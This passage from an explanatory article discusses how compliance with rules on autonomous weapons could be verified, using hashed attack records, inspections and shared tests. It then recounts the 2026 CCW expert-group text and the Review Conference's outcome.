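3. The state sends the hash to a neutral body the same day, but keeps the record.
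4. If someone later disputes the attack, the state discloses the record. The neutral body recalculates the hash and compares it with the one it received.

A match proves that the record existed on that day and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true to begin with. An officer could stage an approval an hour after the attack, so a shorter deadline for sending the hash makes the evidence stronger.

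The times in the record could be as useful as the approval itself. If an operator approved 40 attacks in a row, each two seconds after the alert, inspectors would have reason to suspect that nobody was really checking the targets.

If a state hashes each item separately, it can reveal the time of approval while keeping the sensor picture secret. But an item such as "approved" or "not approved" has only two possible values, so anyone could hash both and see which one matched. The console should therefore add a different long random number to each item before hashing it, and the state should reveal that number only with the item.

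Missing records are a bigger problem than altered ones. If the neutral body only picks records at random from a state's archive, it will never discover attacks the state left out. Inspectors should instead list strikes they have confirmed on the ground and ask the state for the matching records. If one strike in ten has no valid record, a random sample of 29 strikes has about a 95% chance of including at least one such strike. The state could still claim that another force carried out a strike, and inspectors may not be able to reach the sites until the fighting ends.

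This system suits a state that says a human approves every attack, because the state can use it to prove that in a disputed case. It would reveal much less about weapons like those in the two incidents. A drone without a communications link can't receive an approval after launch, and its onboard log is normally destroyed when the warhead explodes. Before launching such a weapon, the state could deposit a hash of the order that specifies the target types, area and time limit. Investigators could later compare the order with the place and time of each impact.

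Outsiders who inspect a weapon can show the absence of human control more easily than its presence. If a munition has no receiver of any kind, nobody can abort its attack, but finding a receiver doesn't show that the software will act on the commands it receives.

Designers could make inspection easier with an arming circuit that needs a coded signal from an operator. Inspectors could then test the circuit without seeing the recognition software. They might pick ten munitions from a store of 500, confirm that none arms without the signal, and seal the circuit boards. But the munition would be useless when jamming blocked the signal, and jamming is the main reason armies want autonomy. Few armies would accept such a circuit unless they expected their enemies to accept it too.

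**Shared tests.** A state could submit its munition to a common set of trials that use the same kinds of decoys, planted faults and jamming for every state. It could cheat by submitting software that behaves better than the software it deploys. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Weapons inspectors could make the equivalent check only during a war.

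States can protect more of their secrets by sharing the test method but withholding the detailed results. An enemy would then know that testers had tried inflatable decoys, but not how often the decoys worked. In the longer Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako wants the United States to promote international standards for testing and accountability. He doubts the value of a total ban that adversaries might evade.

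Delegates have already discussed realistic uses of autonomous weapons, and the legal questions they raise, in workshops described on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN disarmament office. If each state published its answers to the same scenarios, others could check whether two states meant the same thing by human control, but not how their weapons behaved.

If a state publishes its review method, outsiders can hold the state to it, but a written rule is weak evidence of practice. Ukraine's rules require a human to confirm the target, yet according to Meduza, its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The rules may allow an exception for tests, and a published method should include such details.

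### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

For any of these checks, states would need a shared idea of what they are checking. The closest they have is a set of "elements of an instrument" that a group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

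The definition depends on what a weapon can do. The chair recorded that a system's purpose and primary function don't matter, according to a transcript of that day's session published by the United Nations. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its crew approved every attack. This should help outsiders, who would no longer have to prove which mode the weapon was in. They would still have to show that it had such a mode, and the definition doesn't make that any easier.

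The chair took "specific group of targets" to mean that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the particular group themselves, much as in the American definitions. The invented munition therefore falls within the experts' definition too.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest of the text at a meeting the following week, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of war, and specifies how people exercise them. It also calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He did not mention an error rate, a number of trials or a system of inspection.

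Some participants care about the word order in "control and human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to control as well as judgment, presumably because software can also control a weapon.

Earlier drafts are more specific about limits. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, included limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. A later paper by the chair, on which Human Rights Watch commented, included the ability to deactivate the system and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission. The chair's September summary doesn't list these measures one by one, so the table marks them as draft wording.

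| Element | What the owner's evaluator could measure | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target (draft) | The share of attacks on anything else | Wreckage and strike sites, if the state has declared its target types |
| Limits on time, area and number of attacks (draft) | Impacts outside the limits | The same, if the state deposited the limits before launch |
| Only a human can change targets or mission (draft) | Whether faults or false signals can change them | Almost nothing without access to the software |
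| Ability to deactivate the weapon (draft) | The share of abort commands that work, with and without jamming | Whether the weapon has a receiver |
| People can understand its use and effects (final text) | How well crews predict what it will do | Very little, unless crews take part in shared tests |

The final negotiations weakened the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to law other than the law of war. It also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An evaluator can still measure reliability, but another state can't cite an agreed requirement for it when asking to see the result. Dropping traceability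 also removed the most natural basis for attack records.

Türkiye said the text it had agreed to creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. It also said the text shouldn't be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Other states with arms industries probably have similar worries, so the methods that expose the least software, such as attack records and tests of the arming circuit, have a better chance of acceptance.

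### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts let the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years, decide what to do with their text. The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November 2026. The main dispute was whether to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a plan at UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

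The parties instead gave the expert group a two-year mandate. Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but noted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

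Russia had given its reasons at the September meeting. It said that existing law already applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. Outsiders could then hardly ever find a state in breach, because it would have set its own standard. In November, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited by the Greek site Infocom.

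The United States also opposed binding rules, according to the Guardian's account as summarised by the Ukrainian site LB.ua. It has long argued that automatic targeting can spare civilians, which gives it a reason to resist a broad ban. Other governments would find that argument more persuasive if they could see test results that supported it. China took a less definite position in September, welcoming the experts' report and asking for a new mandate that everyone could accept. Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, although it has much to gain from weapons that work under jamming.

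Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would solve none of the outstanding issues. Campaigners agreed, and before the conference Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots also complained that the parties had shut civil society out of many of the discussions.

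The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on all others. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed that the remaining weapons be allowed to target only objects that are military by nature. Outsiders could check compliance with a ban on targeting people more easily than compliance with a general duty of human control. If investigators found a munition, could read its memory, and saw that its software had been trained to recognise people and steer towards them, they would have strong evidence of a breach.

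Even if nobody could verify it, a treaty would affect states that intend to comply, by changing what their engineers build and what their lawyers approve. It would also give an investigator who found wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia a rule to judge it by. Opponents can still fairly question how useful such a treaty would be. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Verification can be partial at first, and the expert group could try out attack records on a small scale during its new two-year mandate.

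States that want to move faster could go to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW after talks there had produced only restrictions, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could require attack records and inspections without needing every military power to agree, but its inspectors would have no right to examine American, Russian or Israeli weapons if those states stayed out.
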